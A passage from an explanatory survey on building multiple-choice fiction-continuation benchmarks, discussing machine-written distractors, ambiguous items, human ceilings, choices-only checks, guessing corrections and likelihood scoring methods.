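Underwood and colleagues informally tested whether frontier models could spot machine-written options and found them very good at it. They gave Claude Opus 5 a mixture of real passages and distractors for a question about an 1871 ladies' magazine. One machine-written option described the sleeves of a walking dress in three clauses and ended by praising their "light and graceful effect". Claude identified it as machine prose because it didn't name a single fabric or type of sleeve, whereas a real fashion writer had to tell readers what to ask for in a shop. Claude also noticed that a distractor taken from a real text was British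 and several decades too old, but a solver needs some knowledge of the period to notice that.

Much smaller programs can also recognise machine prose. For another part of *Chronologic*, the researchers trained a classifier to tell real period prose from imitations by many models. It was right on 88% of new passages, and on 90% when the imitations came from models it had never seen.

Short machine-written options are probably harder to tell from human-written ones. In *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026), a language model estimated how likely it was that answers to student exercises were machine-written. It gave machine-written reflections an average of 87 out of 100 and students' own reflections 69. On short answers, it rated the students' work as more likely to be machine-written than the machine-written answers. This agrees with the HellaSwag experiments, where BERT detected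 longer machine-written endings more easily.

People can also use the style of machine-written options to find the answer, so a high human score doesn't prove that an item requires the story. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) reports that experts correctly identified the source of 87.6% of about 9,000 texts in nine languages. A human ceiling measured with practised readers may therefore partly reflect how well they recognise ChatGPT's writing.

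The two biases shift scores in opposite directions. Under likelihood scoring, a small model may lose points because it assigns a higher probability to machine prose than to the author's. A strong model that sees all the options together may gain points by recognizing machine prose. The difference between their scores will then exaggerate how much better the strong model follows the story.

One remedy is to make the distractors sound more like the author, but asking a model to imitate the style may not be enough. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A program that estimates when a text was written placed most of the results in the twenty-first century, and giving GPT-4o 20 examples instead of one didn't help. Newer models are much better at matching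 a date, though they still exaggerate.

Further training on period prose produced better distractors. The same researchers trained the smaller GPT-4o mini on about 200 passages for $29.50. Experts then saw four answers to each question, one from a real book and three from models, and had to pick the real one. They picked the real passage 56% of the time, the trained model's answer 30% of the time, and GPT-4o's answer 10% of the time.

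A test maker using one novelist's work could train a model on the novelist's other books in the same way. The distractors would sound more like the novelist's writing, but some could still be correct answers.

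## When more than one continuation fits

A distractor that sounds like the novelist and suits the scene may be as good an answer as the real next sentence. Whether it counts as wrong depends on whether the correct option is defined as the one the novelist wrote, the one most likely to come next, or the only one that makes sense after the passage.

### Three meanings of "correct"

In the boat item as it stands, B is a reasonable answer in all three senses. If option A were changed to "Marta counted the money again and put it in her apron", B would still be what the author wrote, but many readers would think it more likely that Marta takes the money, because she has a leaking roof and two letters from the bank. Both sentences would make sense, so the item would no longer have a single coherent answer.

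Even option C is less clearly wrong than it looks. In it, Marta tells the man that her brother wants the boat sold, which contradicts the promise, but she could be lying. A novelist interested in what debt does to an honest person might well have written C. A reader who chose it for that reason would have followed the story closely but would get no credit for the item.

Most tests mix three meanings of "correct". The answer key records what the author wrote, while likelihood scoring picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. Human checks are supposed to ensure that only one option makes sense.

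### How often authors do the unexpected

*Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far stories depart from a language model's predictions. At points throughout each story, Qwen3-32B was given the text so far and generated 100 possible endings. A smaller model then judged whether each one matched the events of the real ending. For short stories from *The New Yorker*, 76.5% of the predictions failed to match on average, and 60.7% still failed when the model had been given at least four-fifths of the story. For stories by leading language models, only 21.5% failed at that late stage. *Echoes in AI* (2025) likewise reports that human-written stories often contain plot elements that models rarely or never produce.

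A predicted ending can miss without being a bad ending. In John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", Richard walks Rebecca home and she shows him her small apartment. With 91% of the story revealed, 45 of the 100 predicted endings missed. In one, Richard pulls her to him and she neither resists nor responds. This ending would be a tempting distractor, but nothing in the situation rules it out.

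These figures don't translate directly into multiple-choice scores, because the model had to invent the ending rather than recognise it. Recognition is easier, and detective stories show why. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (Wagner, Keydar and Abend, 2025) proves that, for any single model of a reader, surprise and coherence trade off. A story can have both only if the reader judges it differently before the solution and in hindsight. In Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, the murderer is the narrator, Dr Sheppard. Few readers suspect him, but afterwards they can see that a chair was moved to hide the machine he used to fake his alibi.

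A multiple-choice item gives the solver some of this hindsight, because the true continuation is among the options. A solver who would never have thought of Sheppard can still consider the option in which he confesses and notice that it explains the chair, but only if the passage contains the clues.

Sometimes no reader could tell which continuation the author chose. Charles Dickens died before finishing *The Mystery of Edwin Drood*, and several other writers supplied endings. Wagner and colleagues use the case to distinguish the ending an author planned from the range of endings that could follow. Even a reader who knew exactly how likely each ending was couldn't say which one Dickens would have chosen. A test maker who cuts a finished novel at the wrong place creates the same problem, except that the answer key marks one of the possible continuations as correct.

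### How strong a distractor can be

A distractor that nobody would choose tests nothing, but making it more plausible may turn it into a second right answer. HellaSwag has both faults, since many of its options are nonsensical and others are as good as the correct answer.

Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, measured plausibility directly. They took 250 questions about everyday situations, not fiction, and had five people rate each option from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Nobody rated more than one option from the same question. Other people saw the whole question and chose the best answer, and they agreed less when the top two ratings were closer.

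In 22.4% of the questions, the option with the highest rating wasn't the official answer. One of these questions is about how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and redeeming themselves. "Proud" averaged 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, but "proud" isn't the official answer. When Palta and colleagues read the mismatched questions, the most common problems they found were ambiguity and options that didn't fit the question.

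A test maker could rate the options of a fiction item in the same way and require a clear gap between the true continuation and its nearest rival. But that would remove many items where the author did something unexpected, and the remaining items would mostly test a sense of what usually happens.

### Checking items with human readers

The usual safeguard is to have people take the test before any model does:

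1. Several readers see the passage and the options, without the key, and each chooses an answer independently. It helps to let them report that no option fits or that several do.
2. The test maker compares their choices with the key and drops items on which too few readers chose the true continuation.
3. New readers answer the items that remain. Their accuracy is the *human ceiling*, the score that attentive people reach on the same items.

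Careless readers can make a good item look ambiguous. Nie, Zhou and Bansal guarded against this in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) by mixing in questions on which earlier readers had almost all agreed. These questions made up about a tenth of the work, and anyone who got fewer than 75% of them right could not continue.

Suppose five readers try four invented items about Marta, and the test maker keeps an item if at least three of them choose the true continuation:

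| What separates the true continuation from its main rival | Votes for the true continuation | Votes for the rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival has the brother at the dinner table while he is at sea | 5 | 0 | kept |
| The rival reverses the promise | 4 | 1 | kept |
| The rival has Marta read out the bank's letter, but an early sentence mentions that she can't read | 2 | 3 | dropped |
| Marta refuses the money in one and takes it in the other | 2 | 3 | dropped |

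The last two items received the same votes for different reasons. The item about the money has two good answers. The item about the letter has only one, but three readers missed the sentence that determines it. The letter item may be the best of the four because it requires a detail from much earlier in the text, yet the majority rule removes both items.

One remedy is to show the key, and the reason for it, to the readers who disagreed. Those who overlooked Marta's illiteracy will probably concede, but those who had her take the money have no reason to. This takes more time, but it saves some of the hardest items.

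With so few readers, luck also affects which items pass. If 40% of all readers would notice the sentence about Marta's illiteracy and choose correctly, the item has about a 32% chance of getting at least three of the five votes. If readers are evenly split between two good answers, the item passes half the time. A stricter rule lets through fewer ambiguous items but discards more good ones. If all five readers must agree with the key, an item that 90% of people get right fails 41% of the time.

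Paperno and colleagues faced the same trade-off with LAMBADA, and they removed a passage after a single wrong guess by the first reader. They note that more readers at that stage could have improved the filter, but they couldn't afford them.

### What the human ceiling leaves out

The human score used as the ceiling should come from readers who did not filter the items. Imagine 100 two-option items on which people can only guess. The three-out-of-five rule would keep about 50 of them by luck. On those 50, the original five readers would average 69%, and their majority vote would be right every time. New readers would average 50%. The 100% human score on the Story Cloze Test has this weakness.

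A ceiling also depends on whether it describes one reader or a group. If three readers are each right 83% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right about 92% of the time. A model that scores 88% would be better than a typical reader but worse than the vote.

### How often readers disagree about stories

Nie and colleagues collected 100 judgements on each of 1,532 items made from short stories. The reader sees how a story begins and ends and picks the likelier of two sentences for the middle. As in a continuation item, the reader has to judge which event fits, but here the ending is already given.

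In 10.6% of the items, most of the 100 readers disagreed with the official answer. One story begins with Sadie on a huge hike and ends with her pushing herself to the peak. Readers chose between two middle sentences, one saying she almost gave up midway and the other that she wanted to reach the top. The official answer is that she wanted to reach the top, but 58 readers chose the other sentence. On most items, readers either agreed almost unanimously or split almost evenly.

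The researchers recruited a second group of 100 readers for 200 items. The two groups' majorities agreed on 97% of these items, but the second group's majority matched the official answers on only 88.5%, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100%. The best model in the study, RoBERTa-large, matched the official answers on 85.3% of the full set, so it had little room left to improve.

No human performance figures exist for *CHAPTERBREAK*. Sun and colleagues used their specially trained model, SuffixLM, in place of a human upper bound, but people might score much higher.

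*Beyond Prompts*, the 2024 benchmark that reused four of the fan-fiction items, calls it "a known fact" that about 60% of the items have no solution, but gives no source. The figure may come from SuffixLM's 59% error rate on the fan-fiction items. If so, the paper treats one model's errors as proof that nobody could have answered those items.

If 60% of the items had no solution, a perfect reader would get the other 40% right and guess correctly on one in six of the rest, for a total of 50%. SuffixLM's best result on fan fiction, 46%, would be close to that maximum. If most of the items do have a solution, 46% is a poor score.

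An item can still be solvable when the story switches to another character, place or period, which is the reason *Beyond Prompts* gives for rejecting items. If a novel alternates between two heroes, for example, readers who have just finished a passage about one have good reason to expect the other next.

### Letting a question decide: Possible Stories

Another approach is to accept that several endings fit and ask a question that picks out one of them. Ashida and Sugawara (2022), in *Possible Stories*, took 1,313 stories from the collection behind the Story Cloze Test and paid writers to add new endings. Each story has four possible endings, and other writers wrote the questions.

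In one story, Cindy plants vegetables and puts up a short fence to keep out groundhogs. In the original ending, the groundhogs climb over it and eat her seedlings. In the three other endings, something else eats the vegetables, spikes on the fence keep the groundhogs out, or no groundhogs get in and Cindy has a good harvest. The good harvest is the correct answer if the question is which ending is best for her crops. But if the question is which ending is most likely when other hungry animals are around, the correct answer is that something else eats the vegetables.

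The endings again had to differ by the right amount. If they were too alike, writers struggled to devise a question with one answer, but if they were too different, a program might find the answer just by matching similar words. Ashida and Sugawara tried six levels of variety on ten stories and chose the second most varied set.

Three people then answered each question, and could also report that it had no answer or more than one. The researchers kept a question only if the majority agreed with its writer, which removed 13.8%. The most common complaint, at 6.8%, was that more than one ending fitted. The final set has 4,533 questions.

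The majority answer of three new readers was correct for 92.5% of the test questions. It was correct for every question about a story in only 76.5% of the stories. Among models not trained on these questions, DeBERTa-large did best, scoring 60.2% and 19.9% on the same two measures. With training, it reached 92.1% and 74.7%, almost the same as the human scores.

The method largely solves the problem of several right answers, but it makes the story much less important. The untrained DeBERTa-large still scored 58.1% without the story, compared with 21.8%, slightly below chance, without the question. One of the writers said that questions requiring the passage were practically impossible to write, except perhaps for small children.

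The boat item would have the same problem. Asking "What would Marta do if she put her promise before her debts?" would make B clearly better than the sentence about the apron, but it would also reveal the promise, which was the one thing the solver was supposed to remember.

### Is relative plausibility enough?

One defence of ambiguous items is that a test only has to compare models. All models get the same items, and a better model should pick the better option more often, even if the other options are possible. If answers to disputed items were random, this would be mostly right. Suppose a fifth of the items are coin flips, and two models score 90% and 80% on the rest. Their overall scores would be 82% and 74%, so the gap would narrow from 10 points to 8 and the order would stay the same.

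Real models don't answer disputed items at random, however. Palta and colleagues report scores separately for the questions where the official answer was also the most plausible and for those where it wasn't:

| Solver | Social questions, clear | Social questions, disputed | General questions, clear | General questions, disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.4% | 71.2% | 92.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-4 | 89.9% | 53.8% | 92.0% | 59.3% |
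| Yi 9B | 91.0% | 73.1% | 85.2% | 74.1% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 67.4% | 53.8% | 67.0% | 55.6% |

GPT-4 did far better than LLaMA-2 7B on the clear social questions, but they tied on the disputed ones, so those questions added only noise to the comparison. Yi 9B, a much smaller model than GPT-4, did better than GPT-4 on both disputed sets. It beat GPT-4 on the social questions overall by 87.0% to 81.7%, a lead of six questions, five of which came from the disputed set. On the general questions, the disputed ones cut GPT-4's lead over Yi 9B from six questions to two.

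Each disputed set has fewer than 30 questions, so the individual percentages are rough. It is also unclear why Yi 9B so often chose answers that people had rated as less plausible. It may rank the options as the test makers did, or it may have seen the answers in training, but neither would make it better at reading.

If a test maker lets a language model decide which of two good continuations is better, the test may reward models that tend to pick the same kind of story. This is a particular risk in fiction. Sui and colleagues cite a popular creative-writing test in which Claude Sonnet 4 gave GPT-5.2's stories 83.8 out of 100 and *The New Yorker*'s 78.6.

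People's shared assumptions can have a similar effect. In one story in *Possible Stories*, the narrator missed breakfast before work. Many writers had a girlfriend bring lunch, but none had a boyfriend bring it.

Nie and colleagues found that model accuracy fell from about 90% on the items with the most human agreement to about 50%, which is chance, on those with the least. They question whether comparing models on the disputed items is useful, and suggest comparing a model's probabilities with the spread of human votes instead. A simpler precaution is to publish the votes for every item, so that anyone can check whether a model still leads when the disputed items are removed.

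## Checking whether the passage is needed

When five readers all choose the true continuation, the item probably has one best answer, but the readers may have found it without using the story. A test maker can check this by removing or damaging the passage and seeing how far the score falls.

### Ways to remove or damage the passage

| Check | What the solver gets | What a high score suggests |
|---|---|---|
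| Choices-only test | the options and nothing else | answer cues in the options, or a good guess about the missing story |
| Filler | neutral text as long as the passage, then the options | the same, but with a normal-looking prompt |
| Another story | a passage from elsewhere, then the options | the same, or a solver that ignores the passage |
| Last sentence only | the end of the passage, then the options | items that need only the last few words |
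| Shuffled sentences | the whole passage in random order | items that don't depend on the order of events |
| Simple classifier | word counts, lengths and similar features of the options | cues that recur across many items |

The choices-only test is the easiest to run, but leaving out the passage makes the prompt's format unusual, and this alone may lower a model's score. Replacing the passage with filler text avoids this problem. The filler should have no characters or plot, so a few paragraphs from a tax guide would do.

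Replacing the passage with a page from another story is riskier, because that page can steer the solver towards an option that happens to fit it. The method is more useful with two different replacements. Suppose a model answers the boat item after a page from an unrelated novel, then after a page from an earlier chapter about Marta, and finally after the real passage. Over many such items, the gain in accuracy from the first version to the second comes mostly from names and the author's style, while the gain from the second to the third comes mostly from the events just before the cut.

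The last-sentence check would catch the boat item's main weakness, which is that "She told the man" follows naturally once he has laid out his money. The shorter passages in *CHAPTERBREAK* serve the same purpose for long texts. Shuffling tests only whether an item depends on the order of the passage. A reader who gets Marta's story in random order still learns about the promise, so an item that models answer well from shuffled passages isn't necessarily bad, but it can't be used to test whether a model follows a sequence of events.

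A simple classifier, like the one Schwartz and colleagues trained on Story Cloze endings, learns only from its labelled examples, so it can hardly succeed by guessing the plot. Its weights also show which features predicted the correct answers. But it can't learn a cue that occurs in only one item, and it can detect that two options are nearly identical only if it has a feature that compares options.

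An item can pass the choices-only test and still require no understanding of the passage. In the Children's Book Test, choosing the candidate that appeared most often in the passage gave the right name a third of the time. The choices-only test can't detect this shortcut because it removes the passage in which the candidates are counted.

### Correcting for guessing

Scores from these checks need the correction for chance that Qian and colleagues describe. With k options, an accuracy of A becomes

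s = (A − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

The formula assumes that the solver knows the answer to a share s of the items and guesses at random among all k options on the rest. The solver's accuracy is then A = s + (1 − s)/k, and solving for s gives the correction.

Schwartz and colleagues' classifier chose the right ending 72.4% of the time when given only the two endings, so s = (0.724 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.448. Under this model, the classifier solved 44.8% of the items and guessed correctly on half of the rest. With four options, an accuracy of 45% gives s = (0.45 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.267.

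Some exams apply the same correction by subtracting 1/(k − 1) of a point for each wrong answer. With four options, 45 right and 55 wrong answers earn 45 − 55/3, or 26.7 points. In their paper on exam-writing rules, Balepur and colleagues suggest penalising wrong answers this way and letting models abstain. If a solver abstains whenever it doesn't know the answer, the number of abstentions is the number of items it would otherwise have guessed.

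The assumption of random guessing is often wrong. On a test made up of items like the boat item, a solver that always narrows the options to B and C and then tosses a coin would get 50% right on average. Its s would be 0.333, although it hadn't solved a single item. Similarly, a corrected score of 0.448 doesn't show that 44.8% of the Story Cloze endings contain a cue. A slight cue in nearly every item could produce the same score.

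The number of items limits how precise the estimate is. The standard error of an accuracy is √(A(1 − A)/n), which for 72.4% on the Story Cloze Test's 1,871 items is 1.03 percentage points. Dividing by 1 − 1/k gives 0.021 on the corrected scale, so a 95% range for s runs from about 0.41 to 0.49. If the 45% accuracy came from only 100 four-option items, the range would run from about 0.14 to 0.40.

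This calculation treats the items as independent. If many items come from the same novel, they may share the author's habits or errors from a badly cleaned file, and the real uncertainty is larger. A test maker can allow for this by recalculating the score many times on random samples of books, keeping all the items from each book together.

### Students who never saw the passage

Psychologists ran this check on people long before anyone ran it on language models. Sorrells and Britton, in *An Improved Measure Of Reading Skill*, trace it to studies from 1972 and 1973. The best-known experiments used the SAT, the American college entrance exam.

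In *Answering reading comprehension items without passages on the SAT*, Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues (1990) gave 197 college students SAT reading questions without the passages, in two experiments. The students scored well above chance, and those with higher verbal SAT scores tended to do better. FairTest's *Selected Annotated Bibliography on The SAT* (2002), compiled by a group that campaigns against the misuse of such exams, gives figures from a later study by Katz and Lautenschlager. Without the passages, students correctly answered 36% of the questions from the old SAT and 43% of those from the new version, compared with 20% expected by chance. Corrected for guessing, the scores are 0.20 and 0.29.

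One possible explanation is that students can use some questions to help answer others. An SAT passage usually has several questions, which together reveal a good deal about it. Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, asked able students from eight schools how they had answered questions without the passages. The students most often mentioned choosing answers consistent with the other questions and working out the passage's main theme from the whole set. These strategies were also more successful than the others.

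Viadero (1994), in *Testing Column*, reports that Powers and Wilson compared 350 students who answered questions without the passages with 10,000 others who had the passages. The students with the passages did better, by up to 21 percentage points on some questions. Since Powers and Wilson had chosen verbally able students for the group without passages, the comparison probably understates how much the passages helped.

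Katz, Blackburn and Lautenschlager tested the explanation in 1991 by mixing up the questions, so that students could no longer easily combine clues about one passage. According to FairTest, scores were not significantly lower than with the questions in order, and were still above chance. Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, found instead that students without the passage guessed better as the number of questions about it increased. The two results are compatible if some questions contain cues of their own and the others become easier to guess when grouped together.

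The two sides also disagreed about what the scores meant. Katz and colleagues concluded that the task largely measured something other than reading the passages. Freedle and Kostin argued that students look for a coherent theme whether or not they have the passage, so a similar skill is at work in both cases. They thought the SAT was probably a valid reading test. (Their report and Powers and Wilson's both came from ETS, the organisation that developed the SAT.)

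Freedle and Kostin had also tried a different kind of check in 1994, using students who had the passages. *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, a reply from the critics, summarises the study. Freedle and Kostin measured 46 features of the passages and 19 of the questions, and looked at which ones predicted each question's difficulty. Passage features sometimes accounted for more than half of the variation in difficulty, while question features accounted for little. This suggests that students who have a passage do use it, even if they could have answered some questions without it.

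The same method would suit fiction. A test maker could record how far the decisive sentence, such as the one containing Marta's promise, comes before the cut, and check whether items get harder as that distance grows. If they do, the solver is probably using that sentence.

Comprehension questions can be written so that they are hard to answer without the text. For *PoTeC*, a German study of people's eye movements as they read, researchers gave the questions to people who had not seen the texts. Their scores were close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

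### Models that guess the missing question

Language models can also reconstruct missing text. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested four models on three sets of four-option questions. Two sets, ARC and MMLU, consist of exam questions. The third, HellaSwag, is the closest to a fiction test because its options are continuations of a short text. The models saw 5 to 25 solved examples, then chose from the options alone. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, they clearly beat a rule that always picks the most common answer letter.

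LLaMA-2 70B had the highest score, 58.5% on HellaSwag. Corrected for guessing, that is 0.447, almost the same as the corrected score of Schwartz and colleagues' classifier on the Story Cloze Test. Balepur and colleagues suggest that style may explain the high score, because people wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones.

The study then tested three explanations for the scores without the question.

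Balepur and colleagues first tested whether models had memorised the answer key during training. A model that had done so should be able to name the correct letter even when the options contain no information, so they showed models the question with four copies of the right answer, with four blank options, or with no options. Accuracy rose slightly above the baseline in only one case, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the letters. The test could not detect whether a model recognised the wording of the right answer, because the options were all identical, blank or missing.

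The second explanation was that some options look right by themselves. To test this, the researchers showed the model each option separately and asked whether it was correct. If the model accepted the right answer, it scored one divided by the number of options it accepted. It scored zero if it accepted only wrong answers, and 0.25, the expected score of a random guess, if it rejected all four. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four options together, so comparing the options must have helped. On HellaSwag, two of the models did better when they judged each ending separately, which suggests that individual endings contained strong cues.

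The third explanation was that models infer the question from the options. Balepur and colleagues had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. Accuracy on ARC and MMLU was about the same as without this step, and on HellaSwag three of the four models improved. A question taken at random from the same test was less helpful than the invented one in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test.

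The researchers then read 50 of the questions LLaMA had invented for ARC, all from cases where the model chose the right answer. In 43 of these, one of the options answered the invented question, and 42% of those questions meant the same as the original, though none had the same wording. So the model could sometimes recover the original question, but in most of the cases it got right, it had answered a different one.

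### Reasoning models without the question

More recent models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which might make them better at this kind of inference. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models on 1,000 items from each of three tests, with and without the question, and with and without reasoning. The tests were again ARC and MMLU, plus SuperGPQA, which has graduate-level questions.

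All the models beat chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning raised accuracy significantly in 25 of the 36 combinations when the models saw the question (27 according to the paper's introduction), but in only 15 when they saw just the options. Letting GPT-5 Mini reason for longer made little difference. On the graduate questions, some smaller models that answered without reasoning did almost as well without the question as with it. The gap widened when they could reason, which suggests that reasoning helped them use the question.

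The researchers also read 180 written explanations, 60 from each of three models, to see how the models reached their correct and incorrect answers. Some models relied on superficial features, including one that picked 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. But the explanations more often described recalling relevant facts, rejecting false statements, noticing what the options had in common or guessing the question. On ARC, when a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if its answer was right and 9% of the time if its answer was wrong.

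The contrast between 83% and 9% is less impressive than it looks, because a model that has chosen the wrong option will usually invent a question which that option answers, and such a question is very unlikely to match the original. The written explanations also may not show how a model reached its choice. GPT-5 could predict more than 90% of the answers from the explanations, but a justification invented afterwards would also match the model's answer. Balepur and colleagues therefore treat the explanations as soft evidence.

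### What a choices-only score leaves open

A model that can answer without the passage may still use the passage when it has it. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 items right from the options alone and 85 with the passage. The passage must have made the difference on at least 25 items. On the others, the model may have relied on the passage, on cues in the options, or on both, and we can't tell which from the two scores.

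To find out whether a model uses the passage, a test maker has to make the story contradict the cue, for example with a contrast set. A model that switches from B to C when Marta's promise changes has used the passage, while one that keeps choosing B has ignored or misread the promise.

Models also appear to use information in the options when they have the question. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compares 27 models on 15 sets of questions in five formats, some with options and some without. Large models that could reason after seeing the options did significantly better than when they had to answer in their own words, which the study attributes to information in the options. A continuation test has no equally simple comparison, because a model asked to continue the story freely would not be expected to write the correct option word for word.

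### A flaw or a legitimate inference

When a solver answers correctly from the choices alone, the items may be badly made, or the solver may know enough to work out what the question was. Balepur and colleagues argue in both studies that researchers should not dismiss this ability. For example, a student who sees four animals might use some biology to recognise that only one is a mammal, and then guess that the question asks for the mammal.

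This defence is weaker for fiction. In a science test, a solver can reject "spiders eat grass" without seeing the question, but doing so takes some of the knowledge the test measures. No option in the boat item is false in that way, because only the story shows whether Marta's brother wants the boat kept or sold.

A solver without the passage can still make a reasonable guess from how stories usually work. From B and C, the solver can tell that a man probably wants to buy the boat and that Marta's brother owns half of it. If the brother wanted to sell, little would prevent the sale, and stories usually include an obstacle, so the solver chooses "kept".

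A question that can be answered by inference, without the passage, is flawed if the test is supposed to measure whether a model remembers something from thousands of words earlier, even if the inference takes clever reasoning. The same question is legitimate in a test of general knowledge about plots.

### Removing the items that models solve

Deleting every item that a model answers correctly without the passage works badly if only one model is used. On four-option items without any cues, the model will still guess the true continuation about a quarter of the time, so the filter discards about a quarter of the good items.

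Removing the items that one model solves without the passage can make the remaining items easier for another model. Suppose a test has 400 four-option items. The length of the true continuation gives it away in 120 items, its style gives it away in another 120, and the remaining 160 have no cue. Model X can use only the length cue, and model Y only the style cue. Without the passage, each solves 120 items and guesses correctly on a quarter of the other 280, for a total of 190, or 47.5%.

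Now the test maker removes the 190 items that Model X got right. This takes out all the items with a length cue, 30 with a style cue and 40 with neither. Of the 210 items left, 90 still have a style cue. Model Y solves these and correctly guesses 30 of the other 120, so its choices-only score rises to 57%. Model X now scores zero, which makes the test look cleaner than it is. A new choices-only check should therefore always include models that had no part in the filtering.

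To reduce this risk, Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2025) used seven models from different organisations in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*. One of their filters removed a question if all seven models chose the right answer from the options alone, each with a probability above 0.8. If the models guessed independently, all seven would be right by luck on about one four-option item in 16,000, so the filter rarely discards a good item by accident. But it also keeps a flawed item if even one model misses the cue. The filter removed 3.5% of ARC, 4.4% of MMLU and nothing from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

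Gupta and colleagues call the removed questions contaminated, meaning that the models had probably seen them in training. But a shared answer cue would produce the same agreement among the models, and the 2024 experiments, which used other models, found little sign that memorisation explained choices-only scores. The difference matters to test makers because they can fix a cue by changing the distractors, but they have to drop a memorised passage.

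Balepur, Desai and Rudinger show how such a repair might work. The question in one ARC item is what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine, the right answer, because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. The researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, and the model then picked the bottle. This is only one item, and the repair changed the right answer. In a test made from a novel, the author has already written the right answer, so the test maker would have to change the distractors.

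### Making every option right once

Balancing the options removes choices-only cues without the test maker having to find them. Balepur and colleagues (2024) recommend doing this with pairs of questions much like contrast sets. To avoid rewriting the novelist's passage, a test maker can instead reuse right answers as distractors, as in *PerCoR*, and make each option right equally often.

A test maker can cut one novel at three places and offer the same three continuations after each passage, so that each continuation is right once and wrong twice. A solver that ignores the passage and always picks the same continuation then gets exactly one item in three right. With two cuts and two options, it gets exactly half. The design also removes the order cue in *CHAPTERBREAK*, where the true continuation is always the option that comes earliest in the book, because here the earliest, middle and latest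 continuations are each correct once.

The cuts have to be far enough apart. If the second passage includes P, the model will recognise P as something it has just read and reject it. With passages of 8,000 tokens, three cuts need at least 24,000 tokens of story, plus room for the continuations. A typical novel is easily long enough. The model must also answer each item separately, because if it sees all three together, it can work out the third answer from the first two.

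Balancing does not remove cues that connect an option to the passage. If the second passage takes place on a ship and only Q mentions a sail, a solver can match the two without following the plot. The farther apart the cuts are, the more such differences there will be. Replacing the passage with an earlier page of the same novel is useful here too, since it shows how well a solver can do using only names and style.

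### Reporting both scores

When a test maker can't remove the cues, they should at least publish each model's choices-only accuracy beside its main score, so that readers can see how much the cues help. This takes little extra work. The two scores should come from the same model with otherwise identical instructions. If the model is trained on labelled items, it should also be trained separately on the options alone. Otherwise, its choices-only score may be low just because it was trained with passages.

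One way to compare the two scores is to put the choices-only accuracy in place of chance in the correction for guessing:

share of the gap closed = (accuracy with passage − choices-only accuracy) / (1 − choices-only accuracy)

Cui and colleagues' system scored 80.6% without the story and 90.1% with it on the original Story Cloze Test, and 69.1% and 82.0% on the revised test. Adding the story raised accuracy by more percentage points on the revised test (12.9 compared with 9.5) but closed less of the gap to a perfect score (42% compared with 49%). Neither measure is enough by itself, so test makers should publish accuracy with and without the story, which lets readers calculate both.

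## Scoring a model's choice

Before anyone can calculate an accuracy, with or without the story, they have to turn the model's output into an answer. There are three common ways to do this:

1. **Likelihood scoring.** A program compares how probable the model finds each option after the passage. The model never sees two options together.
2. **Letter choice.** The prompt contains the passage and all the options, labelled A, B, C and so on, and the model replies with a letter.
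3. **Free writing.** The model gets only the passage and writes its own continuation. A person or another model then compares it with the author's.

The choice of scoring method depends partly on which models the test maker wants to include. Likelihood scoring needs the probability a model assigns to text it didn't write, which companies often don't reveal for closed models. It also works poorly for reasoning models because it doesn't let them reason before answering. Qian and colleagues describe a mixture of the first two methods, in which the prompt lists all the options without letters and the program scores the full text of each.

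### From probabilities to a choice

Likelihood scoring still leaves open how to compare options of different lengths. Three formulas are in common use:

total = log P(option | passage)

mean = log P(option | passage) / number of tokens in the option

gain = log P(option | passage) − log P(option without the passage)

Suppose Marta's story offers two new options. A is "She pushed the money back across the wet hull." and B is "She said nothing at all." If each word and each full stop is one token, A has 10 tokens and B has 6. The log probabilities below are invented.

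| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 | 6 |
| Total with the passage | −28 | −20.4 |
| Mean per token | −2.8 | −3.4 |
| Total without the passage | −40 | −24 |
| Gain from the passage | 12 | 3.6 |

B has the higher total, so it wins under the first formula, but A wins under the other two. With natural logarithms, the passage makes A about 163,000 times more probable than it would be without the passage, and B only about 37 times. B gains less because "She said nothing at all" could appear in almost any story, while a sentence about pushing money across a hull would fit few stories other than this one.

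The two corrections can also give different answers. If A's total without the passage were −31, its gain would be 3 and B would win on gain, but A would still have the better mean.

Taking the mean over tokens can overcorrect for length. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) describes a grammar test in which singular verbs made of two tokens always had a higher mean than their one-token plurals, except early in training, probably because the second token is easy to predict from the first. A long, unusual name in a novel could have the same effect each time an option repeats it. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) points out that if you divide by the number of bytes instead, the score doesn't depend on how a particular model splits words.

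The gain depends on what the model is given in place of the passage. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) found that probabilities for text with nothing before it vary wildly, because models rarely have to produce an excerpt without context. It instead used a short prompt typical of the task, such as "because" in a test about causes. A fiction test could use a neutral line such as "The story continues:".

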